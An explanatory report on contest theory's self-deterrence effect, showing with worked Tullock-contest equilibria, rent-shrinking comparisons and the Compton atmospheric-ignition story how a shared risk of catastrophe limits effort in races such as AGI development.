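# Catastrophe risk as a discount on the prize: the self-deterrence effect in contests

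## What a contest is and why a large prize draws out effort

In some contests, the effort that helps a contestant win also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. The self-deterrence effect is the reduction in a contestant's effort that comes from its own contribution to that risk. Suppose two companies tunnel from opposite sides of a hill towards the same seam of ore. Digging faster improves a company's chance of reaching the ore first, but it also raises the chance that the hill collapses and buries the ore for good. Each company therefore has a reason to dig somewhat more slowly, even if it cares nothing for the other's crew.

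The idea belongs to contest theory, a branch of economics. Much of the recent interest in it comes from the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers define as AI that can match people at any intellectual task. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they disregard its safety, so a race tempts all of them to do so. A developer that lost control of its AGI could lose everything, and so could its rivals. Whether this shared danger slows anyone down depends partly on how strongly the prize motivates them to race, which contest theory has a standard way of explaining.

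### Contests, effort and equilibrium

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, describes a contest by five elements: the contestants, the actions they can take before anyone receives the prize, the prize itself, the cost of acting, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into each contestant's probability of winning. Economists call the actions effort, whether they involve money, hours, soldiers or computing power, and call the rule the contest success function. Political parties spend on advertising to win office, litigants spend on lawyers to win a piece of land, and cities spend on bids to host the Olympic Games. Unlike in an ordinary purchase, those who don't get the prize still lose what they spent.

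Economists predict how much effort contestants will make by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of effort levels, one for each contestant, where nobody could do better by changing only their own. They also usually assume that contestants are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50 percent chance of the whole prize the same as a guaranteed half of it. Under that assumption, the same mathematics also applies to a market that several firms share.

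The simplest contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who introduced the general form in 1980. Each contestant's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everyone's effort. Take two contestants who both value the prize at 100 and pay one unit of money for each unit of effort. If the first spends x and the second spends y, the first can expect to come away with

100 × x / (x + y) − x.

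If the first contestant adds a little effort, its expected winnings rise at the rate of 100 × y / (x + y)² for each extra unit. This rate is the pull of the prize. An extra unit of effort costs 1, so the contestant gains by adding effort as long as the pull is above 1. If both spend 10, the pull is 2.5, and either would gain by spending more. If both spend 40, the pull is about 0.6, and either would save money by cutting back. At 25 each, the pull is exactly 1 and neither gains by changing its effort, so this is the equilibrium. Together they spend 50, half the value of the prize. Each contestant wins half the time, so its expected gain after subtracting its effort is 50 − 25 = 25.

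The same steps work for any prize. When both contestants spend the same amount x on a prize worth V, the pull is V / (4x), which equals 1 when x is a quarter of V. Effort is therefore proportional to the prize, and each contestant spends 250 when the prize is 1,000.

Both contestants would be better off if both made less effort. If each spent 1, each would win half the time and expect 49 instead of 25. But at that point extra effort raises expected winnings at a rate of 25 per unit spent, so the first to spend more gains a great deal, and an agreement to hold back does not survive without enforcement. Corchón also points out that a contestant's best effort does not always rise with its rival's. With a prize of 100, the best effort is about 22 against a rival who spends 10, 25 against one who spends 25, 16 against one who spends 64, and zero against one who spends 100.

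When a contest has more contestants, each puts in less effort but total effort rises. In Corchón's formula, ten equal contestants spend 9 each on a prize of 100, or 90 in total, and the total approaches the value of the prize as the number of contestants grows. A larger prize also attracts more contestants. If anyone who stays out can earn 4 elsewhere, a prize of 100 attracts five contestants, who spend 80 in total, and a prize of 400 attracts ten, who spend 360, so a prize four times as large draws four and a half times as much effort.

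### When the highest effort always wins

In Tullock's simple contest, a contestant who spends twice as much as its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. In other contests, the same gap in spending leaves the lower spender with a smaller chance. Contest theorists model these differences by raising each effort to a power before comparing them. The power measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the probability of winning. When the power is zero, the contest is a pure lottery and nobody has a reason to spend anything. For two equal contestants and a prize of 100, total effort is 25 when the power is one half and 50, as derived above, when the power is one.

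The all-pay auction is the extreme case, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out all of its equilibria. In none of them does every contestant choose a fixed effort. Suppose two equal contestants compete for a prize of 100. If one were known to spend 60, the other would spend 61. If one were known to spend 100, the other would spend nothing, and the first could have won with less. In equilibrium each picks an amount at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. An effort of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time and brings in 30 on average, which is what it costs. The same holds for every other amount, so neither contestant expects to gain anything.

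Each contestant spends 50 on average, so together they use up the entire prize on average. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) reports a result from Alcalde and Dahm that, with two contestants, this level of spending is already an equilibrium when the power in Tullock's formula is at least 2. Two equal contestants can therefore use up the prize even when luck still affects who wins.

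In the all-pay auction too, total effort is proportional to the prize, provided that the prize grows for both sides. If it grows for only one side, total effort can rise or fall. Suppose one contestant's valuation rises from 100 to 200 while the other's stays at 100. In Tullock's contest, the first then spends about 44 and the second about 22, so the total rises from 50 to 67. In the all-pay auction, the first still spends 50 on average, but the second is discouraged and spends only 25, so the total falls from 100 to 75. Kirkegaard showed that this fall depends on each side knowing exactly what the prize is worth to the other. When valuations are private, a small increase in one side's valuation makes both sides spend more. Rival AI developers surely do not know each other's exact valuations, so the private case probably describes them better.

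### A contest for AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, applied this theory to AGI. They call their model an all-pay contest because losers do not recover their investment, but the team that invests the most does not always win. A team's chance of success is a × x / (b + x + y), where x is its own investment, y is its rival's, a is the highest chance its technology allows, and b is the difficulty of the research. Because of b, even a team without rivals may fail. Naudé and Dimitri also changed the teams' goal, so that each team maximizes its chance of winning, subject only to not expecting a loss.

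In an example with invented numbers, the prize is 100, the difficulty is 10 and each unit of effort costs 1. The better team has a maximum chance of success of 80 percent, and the weaker team 60 percent. A team breaks even when the difficulty plus everyone's investment equals its maximum chance times the prize. The better team can therefore invest up to 70, while the weaker team could invest at most 50 even if it were alone. The better team invests 70 and succeeds with a probability of 70 percent, and the weaker team cannot enter without expecting a loss. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams take part and that the number of serious contenders for AGI will stay small, perhaps half a dozen.

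This result depends heavily on what the teams want. If the better team wants profit instead, it has no reason to keep spending until its profit is gone, and the weaker team can enter. With the same numbers, the better team invests 15 and the weaker one 35, so total investment falls from 70 to 50 even though two teams are competing instead of one. Naudé and Dimitri derive this case themselves. Their evidence for a small field was also thin. It consisted of machine-learning patent applications in the United States, where Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead, and they concede that this count leaves out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba.

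A larger prize raises investment in this model as well, and more than in proportion. In the example, doubling the prize raises the better team's investment from 70 to 150, because the difficulty of the research stays the same. A second prize for partial success also makes teams invest more. The authors worry throughout about an AGI that harms humanity, but the teams' payoffs don't include that harm. A winner collects the full prize whether or not its AGI is friendly, so the authors propose a tax that rises with the unfriendliness of the winner's system.

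### How large the prize is

Several arguments suggest that the prize is enormous. Naudé and Dimitri note that advanced economies pay about two thirds of their national income to labour, so a technology that made labour much more productive would be worth a large part of the economy. They also repeat the argument that the first AGI could stop any other from arising. Those who favour racing add that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, a claim that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports in order to oppose. Formal models often assume such an advantage. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where two players decide when to deploy AGI, the second to deploy can expect a market share of about zero.

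Commercial estimates are also very high. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an online essay, cites a company filing that puts the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion, roughly 80 percent of it in business applications. The world market for IT and software is only $5–6 trillion, so the essay infers that the rest must be the wages of office workers whom AI would replace.

The essay denies that the first lab to reach AGI would collect such a windfall, and others also doubt that the winner would take everything. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economic blocs and found that an early lead compounds under some assumptions and fades under others.

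A contest can draw out a lot of effort without being winner-takes-all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize as a function of how many months ahead of its rivals it arrives. One parameter sets how much a lead matters. At zero the prize is a lottery that ignores arrival dates, and at very high values the first to arrive almost always wins. Between those extremes, arriving early improves a lab's chances but doesn't guarantee the prize, for example because customers can switch to a later model. In the paper's illustration, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. The same formula would give a lab two years ahead about a 75 percent chance. If the prize is $1 trillion, the one-year lead is worth about $220 billion in expected winnings.

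### Adding the chance of disaster

In every contest described so far, the prize survives no matter how hard the contestants try. In this report, a catastrophe is an event that destroys the prize for everyone and may also take away what each contestant already has. The survival probability is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe becomes more likely as effort or time increases, given that it has not happened yet.

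Hazards add up over time, but the probability of a catastrophe is lower than their sum. If the hazard is 0.01 per month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.12. The probability of surviving the year is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus 0.12, which is 0.887, so the probability of a catastrophe is about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier. The difference hardly matters for small risks, but it does for large ones. A cumulative hazard of 1 means a 63 percent probability of catastrophe, and no finite hazard brings the probability to 100 percent.

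Hazard can build up with effort in the same way. If each unit of effort in Tullock's contest added 0.0024 to the hazard, the total effort of 50 would produce the same cumulative hazard of 0.12, and each contestant would contribute half.

Corchón's definition of a contest allows the prize to depend on the contestants' efforts, but in the case he works out, effort makes the prize more valuable, which leads contestants to try harder still. A risk of catastrophe reverses this, because each unit of effort lowers what a winner can expect to receive. Even so, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) describe a model in which firms race for AGI if the market is large enough, even though achieving it has a negative expected value. When the prize is safe, effort rises in proportion to its size, but a bigger prize may not draw out more effort when the effort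 that wins it can also destroy it.

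## How a risk of disaster lowers the value of winning

Write q for the probability of a catastrophe and V for the value of the prize. A winner collects V only if no catastrophe happens, so winning is worth (1 − q)V on average. The missing amount, qV, is the discount on the prize. If a catastrophe also costs the contestant something it already has, such as a company's existing business or the lives of the people who run it, and the contestant values that at L, winning is worth

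(1 − q)V − qL.

With a prize of 100, a loss of 50 and a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, winning is worth 80 − 10 = 70. Losing the contest is worth −10, because the catastrophe strikes losers too. The difference between winning and losing is 80, and it would still be 80 if the loss were a thousand times larger. The size of the loss therefore gives a contestant no reason to hold back unless holding back makes the catastrophe less likely.

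### Fixed risk and risk that grows with effort

Suppose first that the risk of disaster, q, stays at 20 percent whatever the contestants do. They are then in an ordinary contest for a prize of 80 instead of 100. In Tullock's contest with two equal contestants, each spends 20 instead of 25. By Corchón's formula, a fixed risk multiplies everyone's effort by (1 − q), however many equal contestants there are. A fixed 10 percent risk turns a $1 trillion prize into a $900 billion one, which gives contestants little reason for restraint.

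The exact factor depends on the model. In Naudé and Dimitri's example, the better team invests 70 when the prize is safe. A fixed 20 percent risk would cut that by 23 percent, to 54, because the research stays as difficult while the prize shrinks. L does not affect effort in either case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains the same result in another form. If disaster is equally likely whichever player deploys AGI, the loss from it is part of the payoff both from deploying first and from coming second, so it cancels out when a player compares the two.

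Now suppose that q rises with the contestant's own effort. An extra unit of effort still improves the chance of winning, but it also raises the chance that there will be nothing to win. The net gain from that unit is

(1 − q) × pull − (rise in q) × (expected prize + L) − 1,

where the expected prize is the chance of winning times V, and the final 1 is the price of the effort itself.

In the earlier contest, each unit of effort adds 0.0024 to the hazard, and both contestants spend 25 on a prize of 100, which gives an 11.3 percent probability of catastrophe. This risk reduces the gain from one more unit of effort from 1 to 0.89. The extra unit also raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.21 percentage points. Since each contestant has an expected prize of 50 if there is no catastrophe, this lowers the gain by another 0.11. The extra unit therefore returns 0.78 for the 1 spent on it,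 even with L at zero, so the contestant does better to cut back.

About half of that fall would remain if the danger came from an outside source, such as an asteroid. Only the other half is self-deterrence in the full sense, because it depends on the contestant's own effort adding to the risk. Real contestants usually face a mixture, because the risk their rivals create is background risk to them.

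### The prize in danger and the loss of what one already has

Each extra unit of effort adds risk, which endangers both the contestant's expected prize and their existing possessions, L. These two losses respond differently to the size of the prize. The table varies only the prize, holding each contestant's effort at 25 units and L at 100. Each entry is a gain or loss from one more unit of effort.

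| Prize | Gain from better odds of winning | Cost from danger to the expected prize | Cost from danger to existing possessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 8.87 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 88.7 | 10.6 | 0.21 |

Making the prize ten times as large multiplies both the expected prize at risk and the gain from better odds by ten, so the ratio between them stays at about 8 to 1 in every row. The value of what the contestant already owns doesn't grow with the prize, so its share of the expected loss from disaster falls from two thirds when the prize is 100 to 2 percent when the prize is 10,000. A large enough prize will therefore overcome a contestant's caution if it holds back mainly to protect what it owns, but if it holds back to protect its chance of the prize, a larger prize gives it more to protect.

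Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, derives the same two parts in a model where players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Loosening the restrictions has no direct downside, so a player weighs only its better odds of winning against the risk of catastrophe. Polborn sets the loss from a catastrophe at 1 and measures the prize in the same units, so the expected loss from a slightly looser restriction is the hazard multiplied by the sum of 1 and the expected prize. If the prize is also worth 1, that sum is 1.5 with two equal players and 1.1 with ten, because the expected prize shrinks as more players share the chance of winning. The loss of 1 stays the same because dying is equally bad for a player however many others die.

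The size of L depends on whose losses count. Polborn assumes for some of his results that the prize is worth no more than L, so a player would refuse a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. He thinks almost everyone would refuse it if the catastrophe were death. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* counts only a lab's enterprise value. In its baseline, three labs compete for a prize worth three times what each lab is already worth, so each lab's expected prize equals its existing value, which is half of what it has at stake. If the prize were ten times larger, existing value would be only one eleventh of the stake. An AGI developer that counts the lives of everyone it cares about has a far larger L than one that counts only its share price, and its fear of disaster fades more slowly as the prize grows.

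### Effects that resemble self-deterrence

In a nuclear standoff, a state holds back because its enemy would strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a simple version in which a first strike costs 10, succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise leads to a disaster costing 100. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is above 37.5, or above 262.5 if the disaster costs 1,000. Here too a worse disaster produces more restraint, but the restraint depends on the enemy's threat being credible. Self-deterrence doesn't require an enemy or a threat, so a company that tunnels alone still has a reason to dig slowly if the hill may collapse. Polborn finds that a single developer would choose a safer technology than competing developers do.

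Polborn also applies his model to criminal gangs fighting for control of a city, where too much violence may provoke the government into cracking down on all of them. As in deterrence, the danger comes from someone else's decision. But the crackdown hits every gang and becomes more likely as violence rises, so it works like a catastrophe.

The contestants in these calculations are risk-neutral, meaning they don't dislike uncertainty itself. They hold back because the added risk lowers their average winnings. Risk aversion doesn't reliably reduce effort, because a risk-averse contestant would like to keep its money, but spending more also makes losing less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Skaperdas and Gan in which whether risk aversion raises or lowers effort depends on liability, roughly how much a loser must pay.

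A catastrophe differs from ordinary failure. If one company's tunnel floods, that company loses the cost of digging, but its rival can still reach the ore. Standard models of investment under uncertainty cap the loss at the money already spent. Extra effort tends to make ordinary failure less likely, as it does in Naudé and Dimitri's model, but it makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe can also ruin a contestant that invested nothing.

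The effect most similar to self-deterrence occurs when the prize shrinks as the contestants spend. Armies fighting over a city destroy part of it, and litigants can use up the estate they are suing over. The economists Alexeev and Leitzel named this rent shrinking, where "rent" is the usual term for a prize that people fight over instead of creating. Contestants spend less when their total spending reduces the prize than they would for a fixed prize.

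Suppose that every unit that either of two contestants spends destroys one unit of a prize of 100. A contestant that spends x against a rival that spends y can expect

The expression (100 − x − y) × x / (x + y) − x simplifies to 100 × x / (x + y) − 2x.

The destruction has the same effect as doubling the price of effort, so each contestant spends 12.5 instead of 25. The prize falls to 75, and each expects a net payoff of 37.5 − 12.5 = 25, the same as if nothing were destroyed, because the saving in effort makes up for the damage. Shaffer (2006), in *War, labor tournaments, and contest payoffs*, finds more generally that contestants adjust their effort to soften the change in the prize, and that their net payoffs stay the same when the prize changes linearly with effort.

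A contestant that cares only about averages would also spend 12.5 if each unit of effort raised the probability of losing the whole prize by one percentage point, instead of destroying one unit of it for certain. Rent shrinking therefore discourages effort in the same way as the danger to the expected prize, but it has no counterpart to L, since the fighting destroys only the prize. The two also differ when the prize grows, because rent shrinking destroys a fixed amount per unit of effort, while the risk threatens a fixed share of the prize. If the prize is 1,000 and each unit of effort still destroys one unit of it, each contestant spends 125, which is again half of what it would spend on a safe prize. If each unit of effort instead adds one percentage point of risk, it lowers the expected prize by 10 units rather than 1, so contestants cut their spending by much more than half.

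The prize can also grow with total effort. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, gives the example of firms whose research adds to knowledge that the eventual winner can use. In his main model contestants always try too hard, even though much of the benefit of their effort goes to someone else. In a worked example, the prize is twice the square root of total effort, so the surplus (the prize minus total effort) is largest when total effort is 1, which gives a prize of 2 and a surplus of 1. Two contestants make a total effort of 2.25, for a prize of 3 and a surplus of 0.75. With ten, the surplus falls to 0.19. They go past the best total because a little more effort there hardly changes the surplus but improves a contestant's chance of winning it. Chung finds too little effort only when decisiveness is low, below a power of one half in this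 example. Self-deterrence has to work against the same motive, since a contestant that makes less effort protects the prize for everyone but gives up some of its own chance of winning it.

### A ceiling on risk

Some people would refuse to go ahead if the risk of catastrophe exceeded a fixed limit. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, briefly worried that the explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly decided that the work should continue only if the probability of this was below about three in a million.

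The evidence for this is weak. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. It casts doubt on how much of her interview with Compton took place, because many of the quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure in Buck's article as one in three million. He reports that Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe said ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to compare with a limit. Whatever Compton decided, the rule in the story is clear enough to compare with a discount.

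A contestant with a ceiling on the risk it will add also holds back, as in self-deterrence, but the ceiling doesn't lower the value of winning. Suppose each of two contestants refuses to add more than 0.048 to the hazard. Each unit of effort adds 0.0024, so neither will put in more than 20 units, but below that limit they ignore the risk. If the prize is 60, each puts in 15 units, as in a safe contest, so the ceiling has no effect. If the prize is 100, each puts in 20 instead of 25, and if it is 1,000, each still puts in 20 instead of 250. A discount on the prize makes contestants a little more careful at every size of prize, but they can still accept more risk when the prize is larger.

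The difference is clearer when a contestant decides whether to go ahead at all. Let G be its expected gain from going ahead if there is no catastrophe, let L be its loss from a catastrophe, and suppose that stopping brings no gain or loss. A contestant that discounts the prize goes ahead whenever the probability of catastrophe is below G / (G + L). Its limit would be three in a million only if L were about 333,000 times G. If G then became ten times larger, the limit would rise to about thirty in a million. A contestant with a fixed ceiling of three in a million would still stop there.

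Polborn thinks that Compton was making a trade-off. Compton wrote that he would accept Nazi rule before running any chance of ending mankind, which amounts to giving victory no weight against a catastrophe. Yet after thinking about it, he was apparently willing to accept a small chance. Polborn compares this to workers who take slightly more dangerous jobs for higher pay, though few would sell their lives at any price. The story doesn't show whether Compton had a ceiling on acceptable risk or discounted the prize for risk, because both lead to the same decision when there is only one prize to consider. To distinguish them, Compton would have had to say whether he would accept a higher risk for a greater victory.

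The two rules also react differently to mistakes in the estimate. Polborn doesn't believe anyone could have known the probability to within a few millionths, because the main danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times its calculated power because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. He suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere, though Bethe would have rejected that too. At 1 percent, a contestant with Compton's ceiling must stop, whatever the prize, while one that discounts goes ahead if the expected gain is more than about a hundredth of the loss from the catastrophe.

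## The self-deterrence effect worked through in a simple contest

When a contestant cuts back because of the danger, the prize becomes safer for its rival too, and the rival may respond by working harder. Finding how much effort both end up making therefore requires solving the whole contest. The example here is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Two equal contestants compete for a prize worth V under Tullock's simple rule, and each unit of effort costs 1. Every unit of effort by either contestant adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, about four times as much as in the earlier example. A catastrophe destroys the prize but causes the contestants no other loss, so L is zero for now.

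Write h for the 0.01 that each unit adds, x and y for the two efforts, and X for their total. The survival probability is then e^(−hX), and the contestant that spends x can expect

V × e^(−hX) × x / X − x.

Without the factor e^(−hX), this is Tullock's contest again.

A constant hazard per unit is a simple assumption that fits a disaster striking at an unknown threshold, if the threshold follows an exponential distribution. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note this in *Racing to Ruin*, a model of two firms that develop a dangerous technology. In the tunnelling example, the hill would collapse after some unknown amount of digging, and the companies could learn nothing about the next metre from the fact that the hill has held so far. In Fudenberg and Koh's model only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger, whereas here the total digging matters because both companies weaken the same hill.

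### Where effort settles

Suppose one contestant adds a little effort. Its chance of winning, x / X, rises at the rate y / X², and since winning pays only if the prize survives, the gain is V × e^(−hX) × y / X². The same effort lowers the survival probability at the rate h × e^(−hX). That costs the contestant h times its expected prize, or h × V × e^(−hX) × x / X. The effort itself costs 1. At the contestant's best level of effort, the gain just covers both costs:

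V × e^(−hX) × (y / X² − h × x / X) = 1.

Equal contestants make equal efforts in equilibrium, so x and y are both X / 2. Then y / X² becomes 1 / (2X), x / X becomes one half, and the condition simplifies to

(V / 2) × e^(−hX) × (1 / X − h) = 1.

V / 2 is what each contestant would expect from a safe prize, and multiplying it by e^(−hX), the survival probability, allows for the risk. The bracket is the difference between two proportional changes. One more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by a fraction 1 / X and lowers the survival probability by a fraction h. When total effort is 25, another unit raises the chance of winning by about 4 percent, from 50 percent to roughly 52, and lowers the survival probability by 1 percent. The difference is 3 percent, and 3 percent of the expected prize, after allowing for the risk, must equal the extra unit of effort, which is the 1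 on the right.

For any positive effort by the rival, a contestant has exactly one best reply. As x rises, y / X² falls, because further effort adds less to a chance of winning that is already high. Meanwhile h × x / X rises, because the contestant has a larger expected prize to lose. The difference between them therefore falls, as does the survival probability that multiplies it. So the net gain from another unit of effort can pass through zero only once, and the contestant does best to stop there. If even the first unit brings no net gain, the best reply is no effort at all.

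With a prize of 100 and a risk of catastrophe, a contestant should spend about 13 against a rival that spends 10, compared with 22 in a safe contest. Against a rival that spends 25, it should spend about 12 instead of 25. It should drop out if the rival spends more than about 57, compared with 100 in a safe contest.

There is also only one equilibrium. Subtracting one contestant's condition from the other's leaves (y − x) × (1 / X² + h / X) = 0, so both can hold only if x equals y. As X rises from 0 to 1 / h, the left side of the simplified condition falls steadily from arbitrarily large values to zero, so it equals 1 exactly once. Corchón's proof of a unique equilibrium does not apply here because it covers prizes that stay fixed or grow with effort. *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* (2021) reports a similar result, under certain conditions, for a game in which people invest in a shared resource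 that becomes more likely to fail as their total investment rises.

For a prize of 100, total effort at the solution is about 27.5, or a little under 14 each. The survival probability is then 0.76 and 1 / X is 0.036, so the condition becomes 50 × 0.76 × 0.026 = 1, apart from rounding. The table gives the solution for other prizes.

| Prize | Total effort if the prize is safe | Total effort with the risk | Probability of catastrophe |
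|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.6 | 4% |
| 100 | 50 | 27.5 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 71 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 95 | 61% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 | 63% |

The danger hardly changes the contestants' effort when the prize is 10, but when it is 10,000, they make about 2 percent of the effort they would make for a safe prize.

### Why effort stops rising

As in the earlier example, only part of the fall in effort from 50 to 27.5 is self-deterrence in the full sense. If the probability of catastrophe were fixed at 24 percent, the contestants would compete for an expected prize of 76 and spend 38 in total. So the lower value of winning accounts for 12 of the 22.5 units by which effort falls, and the other 10.5 come from the contestants' knowledge that their own effort adds to the risk.

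This division depends on the order of the calculation. If the contestants took account of the danger in each extra unit but ignored the risk that had already built up, they would spend 33.3, and the added risk would account for nearly 17 of the 22.5 units. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the same warning about how it divides the blame for a race between two causes.

The difference between fixed and added risk matters more as the prize grows. A fixed risk of 61 percent would reduce total effort for a prize of 10,000 from 5,000 to about 1,930, but effort would still rise in proportion to the prize. Effort stays below 100 only because the contestants themselves add to the risk.

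The ceiling comes from the bracket in the condition, 1 / X − h. As the prize grows, the price of effort becomes trivial by comparison, and the contestants add effort for as long as it raises their chance of winning by a larger percentage than it lowers the survival probability. At a total effort of 100, one more unit raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1 percent and lowers the survival probability by 1 percent. Beyond that, another unit loses a contestant more than it gains, whatever the size of the prize. In the earlier table of gains and costs, the gain in the expected prize from better odds was about 8 times the loss from added danger for every prize, because effort was held fixed. When contestants can choose their effort, a larger prize leads them to add more until that ratio approaches 1 to 1.

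Fudenberg and Koh derive a similar rule from a different model, in which development has no direct cost and a firm that stops keeps earning profits from the technology it already has. When both firms can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither continues once further development would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the hazard, even if its rival had stopped. In their leading example, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows as its technology improves. Multiplying the prize by ten doesn't change the stopping point, because the percentage gains in profit stay the same.

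A larger market can even make firms stop earlier. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms sell the same product and use the technology to produce it more cheaply. Suppose a unit initially costs 1 to produce, the most any customer would pay is 5, and the hazard stays constant. With their numbers, both firms stop after 0.59 units of development time at the latest. If the most any customer would pay is 9, they don't develop the technology at all. Firms that already earn a wide margin gain proportionally little from lower costs, but they would still lose everything in a disaster.

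The ceiling also appears outside the constant-hazard case, in a form of rent shrinking where the weapons that win a territory also damage it. Sanders and Walia (2014), in *Endogenous Destruction in a Model of Armed Conflict*, found that two sides arm very differently in such a conflict than when they fight over a fixed prize. Chang, Sanders and Walia (2015), in *The costs of conflict*, then solved a version in which each unit of arms destroys the same share of the original prize. In their solution, total arms equal V / (2 × (1 + φV)), where φ is the share each unit destroys and V is the value of the prize over all the periods for which the winner holds it.

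If each unit spent destroys 1 percent of the original prize, the two sides spend 25 in total on a prize of 100, 45 on a prize of 1,000 and 49.5 on a prize of 10,000. Their total never exceeds 50, which would destroy half the prize. The limit is below 100 because each further unit destroys the same amount, and so a rising percentage of what remains.

Polborn's model also has a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, although he doesn't describe it as one. In his numerical example, that probability rises linearly as players loosen their restrictions on the technology. With two players and the same decisiveness as here, his formula for the safest equilibrium gives a 14 percent probability of catastrophe if the prize is worth as much as the loss of 1, and 29 percent if the prize is worth ten times as much. The probability never exceeds one third, however large the prize. His players take less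 risk partly because only the most reckless of them creates danger. If that player loosens its restrictions by 1 percent, the danger rises by 1 percent, whereas a contestant in the example here who raises their effort by 1 percent raises total effort by only half a percent.

### Less effort is not the same as safety

With a prize of 1,000, the contestants make 86 percent less effort than they would for a safe prize, but they still destroy the prize more often than not. The reduction is large because they would have made an enormous effort for a safe prize, so it is a poor guide to how much risk remains.

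Making each unit of effort less dangerous doesn't lower the maximum risk either. Contestants for an unlimited prize stop when the cumulative hazard reaches 1, which means a 63 percent probability of catastrophe. If each unit were ten times safer, they would stop at 1,000 units instead of 100 and face the same 63 percent. In Polborn's example, too, the probability of catastrophe doesn't depend on how quickly the danger grows as players loosen their restrictions. Contestants who hold back only because of the danger will offset an improvement in safety by exerting more effort.

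Both contestants would prefer much less risk than this. With a prize of 10,000, each can expect to gain about 1,880 after subtracting its effort, compared with 2,500 if the prize were safe. If each made only one unit of effort, the probability of catastrophe would be 2 percent, and each could expect about 4,900. The risk makes an agreement to limit effort more valuable, but not much easier to keep. Either contestant could raise its expected gain by about 1,570 by making a second unit of effort, so neither would keep to the agreement without enforcement.

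Part of the excess risk arises because each contestant counts only the danger to its own expected half of the prize, even though its effort also endangers its rival's half. If each contestant counted both halves but still wanted to win, total effort for a very large prize would stop at 50 instead of 100, and the probability of catastrophe would be 39 percent instead of 63. The risk would still be very high because the contestants would still gain from taking the prize from each other.

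*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes a similar comparison for its three labs, each of which counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. The probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher in a race than under full coordination. If the labs had no reward for arriving early but still ignored the danger they pose to one another, 63 of those 69 points would disappear. These figures depend on the assumptions of a calibrated model, including the order in which it removes the two causes, but they suggest that a lab's disregard for its rivals' losses is the smaller problem.

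Self-deterrence can also weaken the case for a settlement. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues considered two sides that can either divide a resource according to their strength or fight over it. They argued that the two sides will be more willing to divide the resource if heavier arms make a fight more destructive. They assumed that both sides hold the same quantity of arms whether they settle or fight.

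Chang and colleagues objected that the two sides choose their arms, and will choose fewer if arms do more damage. With fewer arms, fighting destroys less and becomes more attractive. When they let the arms adjust, each side could expect exactly the same from fighting as from settling. Smith and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and wrote that their prediction still holds when arms can differ between the two cases. In their laboratory experiment, participants cooperated nearly a third more often when the damage depended on their arms.

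The theoretical point seems right to the extent that the danger causes restraint. In this example, the saving in effort almost offsets the risk when the prize is 100, since each contestant can expect to gain 24.2, compared with 25 from a safe prize. Contestants in that position would lose little by refusing to negotiate over safety, even though they face a 24 percent probability of catastrophe. But the example covers only one contest, and a risk that seems tolerable once can be disastrous if repeated. If the prize were 100 each time, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 56 percent after three contests and 94 percent after ten.

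Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, observed something like this in a laboratory experiment where participants drew on a shared resource that their use might destroy. When the predicted equilibrium involved more than a negligible probability of destruction, participants destroyed the resource in every case, usually quite quickly. Some versions of the game had a second equilibrium that was completely safe and offered close to the best possible earnings, but participants didn't settle on it. The experiment doesn't test this contest directly, because participants shared a resource instead of competing for a single prize, but it does show that people may cause a disaster even when they would suffer from it themselves.

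### When a catastrophe costs more than the prize

Now suppose that a catastrophe also costs each contestant L, the value of what it already has. Every unit of effort endangers L as well as the expected prize, and the condition for equilibrium becomes

e^(−hX) × (V / (2X) − hV / 2 − hL) = 1.

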